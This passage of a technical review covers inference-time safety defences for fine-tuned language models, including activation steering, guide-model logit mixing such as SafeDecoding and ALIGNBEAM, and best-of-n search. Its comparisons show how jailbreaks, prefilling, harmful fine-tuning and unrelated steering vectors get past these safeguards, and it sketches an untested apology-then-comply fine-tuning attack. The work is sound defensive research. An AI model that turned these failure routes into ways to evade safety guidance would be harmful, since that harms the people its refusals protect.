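The prompting methods did worst, as we would expect when the target has no safety training for a prompt to draw on. Self-Reminder even raised the jailbreak ASR of the medical model. Goal Priority worked much better on the mathematics model than on the others. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because training on worked solutions had made that model better at following the prompt's reasoning.

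DPO and the safety examples stopped most of the direct requests but let through more of the jailbreaks. DPO also lowered the mathematics model's accuracy by 12 points. Starting from the chat model was the simplest alternative and the strongest. It gave an ASR below 1% and a jailbreak ASR of at most 2.6%, and lowered accuracy in medicine and mathematics by about two points. InferAligner needs that chat model anyway, as its guide. For an operator with a benign purpose, InferAligner therefore has a real but small advantage over starting from the chat model.

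InferAligner probably left accuracy unchanged because the gate did not turn on steering for the specialist questions, so the model answered them as it would have without InferAligner. When Wang and colleagues checked the gate at layer 12, it classified every prompt in their test set correctly. With a gate that accurate, a fixed refusal would also have brought the ASR to zero, and they report that their simpler system has a similar effect. The zeros in the table are therefore mainly evidence about the gate. Steering adds a refusal that is written for the request and gives a reason.

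The test was also fairly easy for a gate. The harmful prompts came from the same collection as those used to build it, and even the jailbreaks were built around AdvBench instructions. The harmless prompts were exam problems and financial classification tasks, which don't look much like harmful requests. Wang and colleagues did not report over-refusal on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as those in XSTest. A threshold midway between two averages seems most likely to misclassify these requests.

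Wang and colleagues told their judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to count gibberish as safe. That is reasonable for measuring harm, and the judge agreed with human labels on 98.2% of a sample of 120 answers, compared with 60.8% for string matching. But steering too strongly can make a model incoherent, and this would not be visible in the ASR. They therefore also had answers rated from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). The rating rose with α and came close to 5 at a strength of 4. When they subtracted the guide's vector, the answers became more harmful. This is better evidence than the ASR that the vector itself changes how the target responds.

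### Where the vector has to come from

Wang and colleagues tested whether InferAligner needs a guide by steering specialist models with their own vectors instead. Adding these vectors made the models no safer and seemed to make them slightly worse. In the first version of the paper, they also tried subtracting the vectors. The ASR fell, but the answers were often unclear or irrelevant, and their safety ratings were mostly between 2.5 and 3.5.

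Their explanation is that the specialist models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but had never learned to refuse. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that base models distinguish the two almost as well as safety-trained models do. In a base model, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests mostly reflects the type of request. In a safety-trained model, it also reflects whether the model is about to refuse or answer, because that response is already being prepared at the last token of the prompt. Subtracting the averages therefore gives a good detector of harmful requests in a base model, but a vector that can cause refusals in a safety-trained one.

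The guide does not need elaborate training. Wang and colleagues trained one on only 1,000 general instruction examples and 100 safety examples, and its vectors also steered the targets to safe answers. They suggest that averaging over many prompts picks out whatever the guide does consistently with harmful requests, and that a larger α can make up for a weaker signal. Their results with InternLM, a Chinese model family, are consistent with this. Its chat version had relatively weak safety training, and they had to double α to 8. A provider could therefore build its own guide with little data. An adversary who gets hold of a guide also loses little by damaging it, since training a replacement takes only about 1,100 examples.

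The method also worked on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA's language component comes from the Llama-2 family, so Wang and colleagues could steer it with vectors from Llama-2-chat. They wrote 100 harmful requests that made sense only with a picture. With InferAligner, both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA refused all of them. InferAligner barely slowed generation, whereas Goal Priority's long instructions slowed it considerably. Wang and colleagues conclude that the concepts behind the steering vectors "do not easily change with the model's training".

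That conclusion goes further than the experiments, which covered only benign fine-tuning. Nobody had trained the finance, medical and mathematics models to comply with harmful requests, and LLaVA had been trained to describe pictures. Nothing in this training favoured moving harmful prompts across the gate's threshold or removing the models' response to a push towards refusal. The experiments therefore don't show whether the refusal direction keeps its effect after harmful fine-tuning.

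### SafeInfer: a vector from the target itself

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (*SAFEINFER*, 2024) also steer activations towards safety, but they take the vector from the target model itself. They wrote roughly 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers, followed by one more question. They ran the target model on these prompts and averaged the outputs of certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. The steering vector is the sum of these averages. They add it, scaled by half, at layer 9 for every request, with no gate.

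A further step changes the next-token probabilities. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same family on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, so that it would begin its answers with "Sure" where a safe model would begin with "Sorry". For each token generated, the method lowers the probability of tokens that are likely under this harmful model.

Most of SafeInfer's protection seems to come from the harmful model. The table gives the ASR of Llama-2-7b-chat on three sets of harmful questions:

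| Method | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | TechHazardQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.00% | 49.09% | 43.00% |
| Vector only | 14.62% | 23.64% | 45.57% |
| Harmful model only | 1.92% | 5.45% | 8.85% |
| Both | 2.69% | 3.64% | 6.14% |

The vector alone helped on AdvBench and HEx-PHI but not on TechHazardQA, a set of questions about misusing technology. On AdvBench, the harmful model did slightly better without the vector than with it. (The starting rates look high for a model that usually refuses AdvBench requests. The judge was probably the reason, since Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each answer raised ethical concerns, which is a broader question than whether it helped with the request.)

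The target in these tests was a safety-trained chat model, so its activations already carried a tendency to refuse that safe demonstrations could bring out. Wang and colleagues' specialist models had no such tendency, and their own vectors did not help them. A vector from the target therefore seems useful only while the target can still refuse, and harmful fine-tuning removes that ability. A hosting provider could save the vector before a customer's training begins, but the original model would then be the guide.

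Banerjee and colleagues did test one kind of change to the weights. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat with ROME, a technique that changes individual facts stored in a model. Such an edit is small compared with fine-tuning and is not designed to remove refusals. Even on the edited model, the vector was the weaker component. Used alone, it raised the ASR on AdvBench from 13.08% to 15.00%, while the full method lowered it to zero.

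### The cost to harmless requests

SafeInfer doesn't need a gate because its steering is mild. On XSTest, over-refusal in the Llama model rose only from 17.83% to 20.09%. Steering strongly enough to stop nearly every jailbreak causes much more unintended damage. *PatchBench* (2026), which measures such damage from changing activations, includes ungated refusal steering as a control because it makes the model refuse many harmful prompts but also gives noticeably worse answers to benign ones.

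Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ALPHASTEER*, measured the trade-off on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 100 harmful AdvBench requests in seven kinds of jailbreak, the safe prompts from XSTest, and mathematics problems from GSM8K:

| Steering method | Jailbreaks blocked | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
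| Surgical (refined vector on every prompt) | 82.8% | 62.0% | 80% |
| CAST (gated) | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

With the plain refusal vector, the model blocked every attack but answered almost none of the safe XSTest prompts, and it solved fewer of the mathematics problems. Surgical, which subtracts the part of the vector associated with false refusals, reduced the damage but still lost 30 points on XSTest. CAST adds its vector only if the prompt's activations resemble those of known harmful prompts. With it, all three models that Sheng and colleagues tested got every mathematics problem wrong. The researchers think CAST's threshold misclassified the problems as malicious requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) likewise describes how gates with fixed thresholds can trigger steering on harmless mathematics, because the activations of harmful and benign prompts often overlap.

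InferAligner's gate evidently did not have this problem with the mathematics questions in GSM8K, but an operator can't assume that a gate will work on a subject it was not tested on.

AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' own method, has no gate. It computes a different push for each prompt by multiplying the prompt's activations h by a matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues aim to choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. They write Δ as a product of two matrices, Δ̃P, and find one after the other.

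The matrix P removes the directions found in the activations of benign prompts. To build it, the method collects the activations of many benign prompts as the columns of a matrix H and computes the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. If an eigenvector has eigenvalue zero, none of the benign activations has a component in that direction. These eigenvectors span the *null space*, and projecting onto it turns every benign activation in the collection into zero. Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so in practice the method treats the smallest few per cent as zero, and benign prompts are still steered very slightly.

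They then fit Δ̃ by least squares, with a penalty on large values, so that it maps what is left of each harmful prompt's activations to r.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose all benign activations lie on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). P keeps only the part of an activation at right angles to that line, so the harmless prompt at (1, 2) becomes (0, 0) and gets no push. The harmful prompt at (3, 0.5) becomes (2.2, −1.1), which Δ̃ turns into the full refusal vector. If fine-tuning moves the harmful prompt to (1.8, 0.5), P gives (1.24, −0.62), which points the same way but is 56% as long, so the prompt gets 56% of the push. InferAligner's gate would have stayed shut and given it none.

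A graded push may therefore weaken more gradually as a model changes. The operator would still need to refit it, because fine-tuning also moves benign activations, and a matrix P built from the old ones would no longer cancel the new ones. Sheng and colleagues didn't test any of this. They used three chat models whose safety training was intact, and took r from each model's own refusals. The mathematics would allow an operator to use a guide's vector as r, but an altered target might not respond to it.

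AlphaSteer nearly removed the trade-off on the intact models. It blocked 97.3% of jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B and 98.2% on Gemma-2-9B, and lowered each model's XSTest score by less than three points. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it blocked only 63% of attacks that hid the request in a cipher. Sheng and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, or much larger models.

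### Steering for other purposes can weaken refusals

Operators also steer activations for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making a model more agreeable or making it respond in a particular format. Several studies from 2026 found that this can undo some of a model's safety training without changing its weights.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two steering vectors that a developer might plausibly want, both built using only benign prompts. A compliance vector, meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, cut these refusals from 2% to zero in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but raised the model's ASR on 400 direct harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. A second vector, meant to make the model answer in JSON, raised valid JSON output from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but also raised its ASR on the harmful requests from zero to 11.5%.

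Predictably, a vector against refusing harmless requests also suppresses refusals of harmful ones. The JSON result is more worrying, because a developer would have no particular reason to check safety after changing the output format. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the next-token distribution most over the first few tokens of the answer, where Qi and colleagues had found most of the effect of safety training. A JSON answer has to start with a bracket, which prevents the model from starting with an apology, as it often does when refusing.

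Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six chat models towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested them on harmful requests with and without simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50. The meaning of the trait was a poor predictor of the effect. For example, steering towards coordinating with other AIs made the models refuse more.

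The angle between the trait's vector and the model's refusal direction did predict the effect. Vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction made jailbreaks more successful, while those that pointed partly along it made them less successful. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in how much each vector changed the attack success rate under one of the jailbreaks. It explained almost none in the smallest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

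Another steering vector can close InferAligner's gate. Xiong and colleagues point out that adding αv to a model's activations changes any linear score w · h by α(w · v). In the two-dimensional example, a formatting vector that added (−1.2, 0) to every prompt would move the harmful prompt from (3, 0.5) to (1.8, 0.5), where fine-tuning also moved it, and the gate would stay shut. An operator who uses both kinds of steering should therefore compute the gate from activations that the other vector has not changed, or refit the gate with that vector switched on.

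The operator can also make the other vector safer. Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector along the refusal direction, which consistently reduced the vector's effect on the ASR. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that such subtraction does not fully restore safety. Its method instead learns which component of a vector reduces safety and removes it. Xiong and colleagues had some success mixing harmful prompts into the data they used to build the compliance vector. They recommend repeating the safety tests whenever a developer changes a steering vector, its strength or the layers it applies to, much as one would after changing the weights.

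## Mixing the next-token probabilities of two models

Several methods steer a target model by combining its next-token distribution with that of a second model, the guide. The guide's distribution depends on the request and the answer so far, so unlike a fixed steering vector, the guide can adapt at every step. The operator has to run both models, and they usually need the same vocabulary because the software compares their probabilities token by token.

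### One step, worked through

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

P(v) = α · P_guide(v) + (1 − α) · P_target(v)

Here v is a token and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the guide. Suppose a user asks for something harmful and only three tokens could plausibly open the answer. The guide gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90. One target has had no safety training and leans towards "Sure". An adversary has trained another until it almost always begins with "Sure". With α = 0.5, the sums are:

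| Token | Guide | Untrained target | Mixed | Target trained to comply | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.005 | 0.4525 |
| "Sure" | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.360 | 0.99 | 0.505 |
| "The" | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.005 | 0.0425 |

With greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, the target opens with "Sorry" before the adversary fine-tunes it and with "Sure" afterwards. The guide's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the adversary got past the guide only by making the target more confident.

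A larger α prevents this. In the worst case, the target gives "Sure" a probability of 1 and "Sorry" a probability of 0. "Sorry" then wins if

0.90α > 0.02α + (1 − α), which means α > 1/1.88 ≈ 0.532

So when α is above about 0.532, no amount of training can make "Sure" more likely than "Sorry". But "The" can also open a harmful answer, and the guide already gives it a probability of 0.08. An adversary who trained the target towards "The" would raise the threshold to 1/1.82, or about 0.549. In general, if the guide's top token leads its second choice by a margin m, the top token wins whenever α is above 1/(1 + m), whatever the target's weights are. The margin is at most 1, so this threshold is never below one half. A less certain guide needs a larger α. With a margin of 0.25, α has to exceed 0.8.

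This result is unusually strong because premise 4, that the altered model's output still follows the guidance, follows from arithmetic. But it holds only for the steps at which the software mixes the probabilities, since the target generates the rest of the response alone. It also holds only under greedy choice. At α = 0.55, mixing with the target that was trained to comply still gives "Sure" a probability of 0.457, so software that samples would pick it nearly half the time, and a user who got a refusal could ask again. The bound also protects the guide's top token even when a jailbreak has made that token "Sure".

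An operator could mix at every step with α close to 1, but the user would then get the guide's answers, and the guide is usually a much smaller model. Much of the design work in this family of methods goes into using the guide as little as possible.

### Proxy tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, combine logits instead of probabilities. They use three models: a large target M, a small tuned guide M⁺, and the small model M⁻ from which the guide was made. At each step they compute

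P(v) = softmax( s_M(v) + s_M⁺(v) − s_M⁻(v) )

where s stands for a model's logits. The difference between the two small models is what tuning changed, and the method adds that change to the large model. All three must share a vocabulary, though the target can come from a different family. The operator needs the target's logits but not its weights.

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the rule is equivalent to

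P(v) ∝ P_M(v) · P_M⁺(v) / P_M⁻(v)

Suppose M⁻ has the same probabilities as the untrained target in the example. Tuning then multiplies the probability of "Sorry" by 18 and the probability of "Sure" by about 0.029. If we apply those factors to the target that was trained to comply and renormalize, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.75 and "Sure" 0.24. Proxy tuning therefore produces a refusal where the equal mix failed to.

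However, no setting makes the refusal certain. The two factors favour "Sorry" over "Sure" by 630 to 1. The adversary's target makes "Sure" 198 times as likely as "Sorry", which is not quite enough to outweigh them, but further training could take it past 630. Liu and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies the difference between the small models by a strength parameter. A higher strength would raise the threshold but not remove it.

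Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and its base version to steer larger Llama-2 base models. They measured toxicity with ToxiGen, which prompts a model with hateful statements and records how often the continuation is toxic. Proxy tuning cut the rate from 70.4% to 0.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to zero for the 70-billion-parameter model. On open-ended instructions, the steered 70B model had a win rate of 88.0%, close to the 90.4% of Meta's own chat version, but it solved only 32.0% of school mathematics problems, compared with 51.8% for the chat version. All the steered Llama models were base models, and ToxiGen doesn't test whether a model complies with harmful requests, so these results are only weak evidence about how proxy tuning would affect a model trained to comply.

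Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, do a similar subtraction without a second model. They train two system prompts, stored as vectors instead of words, one to make the target refuse harmful requests and the other to make it comply. At inference they run the target with each prompt and subtract a multiple of the second set of logits from the first. They tested two "uncensored" Llama models, which other developers had fine-tuned on instructions without any safety examples. With an ordinary safety prompt, 50.4% and 72.0% of the models' answers to harmful requests were harmless. The subtraction raised these figures to 92.2% and 98.6%. The method fails premise 1 because an adversary's fine-tuning would change the model that produces both sets of logits and for which the prompts were trained.

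### SafeDecoding

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that when a jailbreak succeeded against Vicuna, a chat model with fairly weak safety training, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token, but tokens such as "Sorry" still ranked near the top. The method therefore tries to make tokens like "Sorry" the most probable.

The guide is a LoRA fine-tune of the target itself. Xu and colleagues gave the target 36 harmful requests, had GPT-4 pick out the responses that were clear refusals, and trained on at most 72 of them, which took under a minute. At inference, the software first narrows the choice of tokens. It takes the top k tokens from each model and keeps those on both lists, using the smallest k that leaves at least five. It then scores each one:

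P(v) = P_target(v) + α · (P_guide(v) − P_target(v))

This is the same weighted average in a different form, but Xu and colleagues set α to 3. The score becomes three times the guide's probability minus twice the target's, which lowers the scores of tokens that are more probable under the target than under the guide. For the target that was trained to comply, "Sorry" would score 2.69 and "Sure" −1.92.

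The narrowing step undermines this. "Sorry" gets a score only if it is on both lists. If fine-tuning has pushed it far enough down the target's ranking, five other tokens will match first, the search will stop, and "Sorry" will not be a candidate. The target's weights can then determine the outcome whatever the value of α.

SafeDecoding mixes the two models' probabilities for only the first two tokens of the answer, because safety training has been found to mainly affect the opening. This stopped most jailbreaks on Vicuna. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 4% for GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and from 100% to zero for DeepInception, which nests the request inside layers of fiction. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, barely changed, from 6.70 to 6.63. The guide model alone scored 3.46, because it had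 learned to refuse harmless requests too. Generation took 7% longer per token.

The results were much weaker on Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama-2. The ASR on AdvBench fell only from 90% to 66%, and DeepInception still succeeded every time. Xu and colleagues counted refusals by string matching, which probably understates the improvement on AdvBench, where GPT-4's average harm rating fell from 3.44 to 1.84 out of 5. But its average rating for DeepInception rose from 3.04 to 3.60.

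Part of the trouble may be that the guide was made from Dolphin, which produced refusals to train on only after the team wrote a special system prompt. A guide made from another model might have done better. Xu and colleagues also trained a single guide on Vicuna with refusals from several models, and it protected Llama-2 and Guanaco, another chat model, about as well as guides made from those models did. They did not report testing it on Dolphin.

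When the two models' probabilities are mixed for only two tokens, the target model can also refuse a request at first and then comply with it, as it did in 31 of 250 responses.

### Deciding when to use the guide

SafeDecoding uses its guide at fixed positions. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, use theirs whenever the target is unsure. The rule is:

next word = the guide's, if maxᵥ P_target(v) < γ; otherwise the target continues

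Nudging sets the threshold γ to 0.3 or 0.4, on the reasoning that base models tend to be uncertain at the points where a chat model would behave differently. In one comparison, a threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of those points while flagging only 11% of all tokens. The two models need not share a vocabulary, because the software inserts whole words. The chat model supplied about a tenth of the tokens in most tests, and nudging a 70B Llama-2 with the 7B chat model added about 15% to the running time.

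Nudging mostly aims to make base models follow instructions, and it does this well. GPT-4o also rated the nudged models' answers to safety-critical prompts as safer than the base models' own. But Fei and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the base model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Harmful fine-tuning by an adversary makes the target more confident about complying, especially over the first few tokens. It would therefore tend to switch Nudging off, so premise 3 fails however good the guide is. In the three-token example, both targets give "Sure" a probability of at least 0.70, which is above the threshold, so neither would get any guidance.

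Disagreement between the two models is a better signal. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, get it almost for free from speculative sampling, a technique for speeding up large models. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass, which is quicker than generating them one by one. Here the small model is also the guide. For every seven tokens, the software computes the match ratio:

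β = (number of drafted tokens accepted) / 7

A high ratio suggests a harmless request, which both models would answer similarly. The software then chooses among tokens that both models rank highly and gives the guide a weight of 0.3. When the ratio is low, it considers the top tokens from either model and raises the guide's weight to 0.8. These settings are for Llama-2. The two models must share a vocabulary.

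Taking tokens from either model's list closes the gap in SafeDecoding, because "Sorry" remains available even when it is missing from the target's list. With a weight of 0.8 on the guide, greedy decoding picks the guide's top token whenever the guide gives it a probability more than 0.25 above that of any other token. A target trained to comply would also disagree with the guide more, which should trigger the stricter mode. But every answer starts in the lenient mode and stays there for at least seven tokens, so the guide has to be able to redirect an answer that has already begun badly.

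Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs, a 1.1-billion-parameter model called TinyLlama, to refuse even after the start of a harmful answer. They tested this with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first tokens of the answer and the model has to continue. With 20 tokens written in advance, the results were:

| Target | No defence | SafeDecoding | Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding |
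|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 34.24% | 34.55% | 5.76% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 32.42% | 30.61% | 5.45% |
| Vicuna-7b | 68.79% | 68.79% | 10.30% |

SafeDecoding had almost no effect, presumably because its guide had learned to refuse only at the start of an answer. On Vicuna, the speculative method achieved a lower ASR than the 26.67% left by fine-tuning the target itself to recover from bad openings. It also caused little over-refusal. On XSTest, the 7B Llama model refused 20.0% of harmless prompts without a defence, 20.8% with the speculative method and 28.4% with SafeDecoding.

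Unlike the other methods, it also made generation faster, cutting the 13B model's time per token by 29%. However, the model's score on GSM8K fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, because a guide this small is poor at mathematics.

All three targets were chat models with unaltered weights, so these experiments did not test the method on an altered target. Prefilling imitates one effect of harmful fine-tuning, a compliant opening. But a fine-tuned target would keep favouring harmful tokens for the rest of the answer, and the method gradually changes its threshold and the guide's weight as the answer gets longer. The method is still the most promising design here for an altered target.

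### How ALIGNBEAM translates between vocabularies

The need for a shared vocabulary is an obstacle when, for example, a company has a medical model from one family and the best small guide belongs to another. One solution is to work with bytes, the units in which computers store text, since every model's tokens are made of them. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applies proxy tuning this way, steering Llama-3.1-8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 models. The steered model consistently did better than both the Llama base model and the small tuned guide, but the experiment demonstrated the transfer of post-training in general and did not test resistance to attack.

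ALIGNBEAM, a method that Chawla and colleagues published in June 2026, matches the two models' tokens by their text instead. At each mixed step, the software converts the guide's 50 most probable tokens to text and encodes each with the target's vocabulary. If the result is a single token, the software gives it the usual weighted average, with α = 0.5 by default. The default version drops any text that splits into several tokens, which happens to about 12% of the guide's tokens when the models come from different families. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

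The candidates all come from the guide's list, so the target cannot exclude a refusal token as it can in SafeDecoding. However, a refusal token can still be lost in translation between the two vocabularies. If the guide gives a high probability to opening with "Unfortunately" but the target's vocabulary splits that word in two, the default version would drop it, and the refusal would have to start with another word.

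The answer takes shape in three phases:

1. The software mixes the two distributions for the first token and keeps the top three tokens, each of which starts a separate draft.
2. It extends each draft greedily with mixed probabilities until the drafts are six tokens long.
3. The target finishes all three drafts alone. A judge, which is another copy of the guide model, rates them for harm from 1 to 5, and the user gets the safest.

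At α = 0.5, the guide's weight is too low for the bound to apply, however confident the guide is. The three drafts partly make up for this. In the worked example, the target that was trained to comply puts "Sure" first, but "Sorry" comes second and would start its own draft. The judge could still choose that draft if it stayed a refusal to the end.

### How well ALIGNBEAM works

Chawla and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the guide for all five targets. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, before and after. HarmBench, like AdvBench, consists of direct requests.

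| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 17.5% → 94.4% | 15.0% → 79.6% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2% → 80.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9% → 95.8% | 61.7% → 80.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |
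| Average | 38.1% → 91.5% | 25.9% → 76.4% | 19.5% → 21.0% |

These figures come from string matching, which overstates the gain, although Chawla and colleagues describe it as conservative. Base models often respond to harmful requests with harmless gibberish, which lowers their starting scores. A classifier trained to recognise harmful answers rated 66.5% of the AdvBench answers safe before and 97.2% after, an improvement of 31 points instead of 53. This is still a large effect, since harmful answers fell from about a third of the total to under 3%.

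Most of the effect comes from very few tokens. On the Llama base model, with α raised to 0.85, starting three drafts without any further mixed steps brought AdvBench refusals to 30.4%. Three mixed steps brought them to 92.7%, and twenty to 97.3%. With six mixed steps, refusals rose with the weight α, from 41.2% at 0.1 to 81.0% at 0.25 and 94.4% at 0.5, and then levelled off.

An α of 0.5 may not be enough against an adversary. An equal mix was enough to overrule the base model because that model had never learned to favour "Sure" strongly. An operator who expects harmful fine-tuning has a good reason to set α higher, and this seems to have little downside, since over-refusal was no worse at 0.75 than at 0.5.

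To see how much the guide's safety training contributes, Chawla and colleagues replaced the guide with the base version of the same model. AdvBench refusals on the Llama target fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, and HarmBench refusals from 79.6% to 52.1%. They credit the remaining gain to the search over several drafts. That seems inconsistent with the depth sweep, where starting three drafts added only 13 points. The base guide probably refuses too, since Qwen3-8B-Base, from the same developer as the guide, refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests on its own.

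The guide's quality also matters. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the target, a 7B guide produced refusals on 94.6% of HarmBench requests, and a 0.5B guide on 70.7%. The smaller guide also caused more over-refusal (62.8% compared with 41.1%) on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. But a guide can still work when it is much smaller than its target. The usual 3B guide raised Llama-3.1-70B's refusals on AdvBench from 16.4% to 87.3%.

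A cruder method did about as well on the direct requests. Chawla and colleagues forced the Llama base model to begin every answer with a sentence saying that it could not comply. The model then refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests and 82.0% of HarmBench requests, slightly more than with ALIGNBEAM. It also refused 29 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 26 with ALIGNBEAM and 10 with no defence. So for this target, a fixed sentence could provide much of the guide's benefit, and the guide has only a small advantage on harmless requests.

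Over-refusal is the main drawback for ordinary users. On XSTest, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Some of those refusals may be correct, because Chawla and colleagues ran all 450 prompts, including the unsafe ones. The figure is also unstable, since another run with the same main settings gave 24.4%.

The method also slows the Llama model, from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds per answer. Finishing the three drafts takes nearly 70% of the running time, so mixing more tokens adds relatively little time. With a single draft and no judge, answers take about twice as long as normal, and Chawla and colleagues estimate that this setting keeps 80% of the safety gain. Accuracy on specialist tasks, measured with a single draft, fell by only 0.4 points in both mathematics and medicine.

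### Where ALIGNBEAM fails

ALIGNBEAM made little difference to the framed requests in WildJailbreak. Refusals rose by between 2 and 7 points on four of the targets and fell by nearly 10 on the finance model. Chawla and colleagues attribute the fall to string matching, which misses the guide's refusals when their wording is not on the list of refusal phrases. But the automated judge also rated slightly fewer of the finance model's answers safe, 41.4%, down from 43.2%.

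They attribute the weak results to the short length of the mixed opening, because a framed request can lead to harmful content well after the sixth token. The guide may also contribute. If the framing leads a 3-billion-parameter guide to open with "Sure", mixing makes "Sure" more likely. This problem would affect the whole family of methods, and Chawla and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Base suggests that it does. With a 7B guide, the share of WildJailbreak answers that the judge rated safe rose from 20.1% to 35.1% with ALIGNBEAM, 32.4% with SafeDecoding and 31.5% with proxy tuning. On AdvBench, all three scored above 96%.

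A guide that is easier to fool than its target can make the target's answers less safe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its safety training intact, gave safe answers to 62.2% of WildJailbreak prompts on its own and 52.0% with ALIGNBEAM. The wealth-management version's safe-answer rate fell by more, 18.5 points, although its answers to direct requests became somewhat safer. An operator with a benign purpose therefore can't assume that adding a guide will do no harm. If the fine-tuned model has kept most of its refusals, a small guide may improve its answers to direct requests, most of which were already safe, and worsen its answers to disguised ones.

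DeepSeek-Math had a different weakness. With six mixed tokens, it would begin with a refusal and then answer the harmful request anyway. Its training had taught it to answer questions, but not how to continue after "I cannot help with that". Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens for this model, which made the problem much rarer but did not eliminate it. String matching counts these answers as refusals, so the refusal rates can be too high.

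A hostile customer could produce this behaviour on purpose by uploading examples in which a harmful answer follows an apology. The guide could then write the apology during the mixed steps, and the target could continue with the harmful answer without ever having to outweigh the guide. ALIGNBEAM's software might help, because at the default settings the target gets only 26 more tokens if the mixed opening contains a standard refusal phrase. That would cut off a long set of instructions but not a short answer, and an apology in unusual words might not trigger the limit. Chawla and colleagues did not test this. They suggest conversations over several turns as an obvious place to start, because an attacker could build up the context gradually while the guide controls only the first few words of each reply.

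## Searching for a safe continuation with a reward model or a judge

The software can have the target generate several continuations and use an evaluator to choose among them, instead of mixing a guide's probabilities into the target's. ALIGNBEAM does this in its last phase, when a judge picks the safest of three drafts. The evaluator can be a reward model, a safety classifier or the target itself. Harmful fine-tuning can corrupt the evaluator if the evaluator is the target. It can also make the target generate only harmful continuations, which leaves even a perfect evaluator with no safe option.

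### Sampling whole answers

In the simplest search, best-of-n, the software samples n complete answers from the target, scores each with a reward model and returns the best. Researchers still use it as a baseline for newer methods, as in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026). If a share p of the target's answers to a prompt is safe, n independent samples include at least one safe answer with probability

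1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Safe share p | 3 samples | 10 samples | 100 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 65.1% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

When p is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of samples needed. The adversary does the extra training only once, but the operator has to draw the extra samples on every request.

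An operator can't work out p for a particular prompt from an attack success rate (ASR). A model with an ASR of 90% might answer every harmful prompt safely one time in ten, so ten samples would usually include a safe answer. Or it might always refuse a tenth of the prompts and never refuse the rest, so extra samples would not help.

The evaluator also makes mistakes. Suppose it classifies 90% of safe answers and 90% of harmful answers correctly, and the software returns any answer the evaluator approves. If the probability that a sampled answer is safe is p = 0.1, the evaluator approves safe and harmful answers equally often (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so half of the approved answers are harmful. If p = 0.01, about 92% of them are harmful. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the evaluator approves at least one answer, but doesn't change these proportions.

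### Scoring the answer as the target writes it

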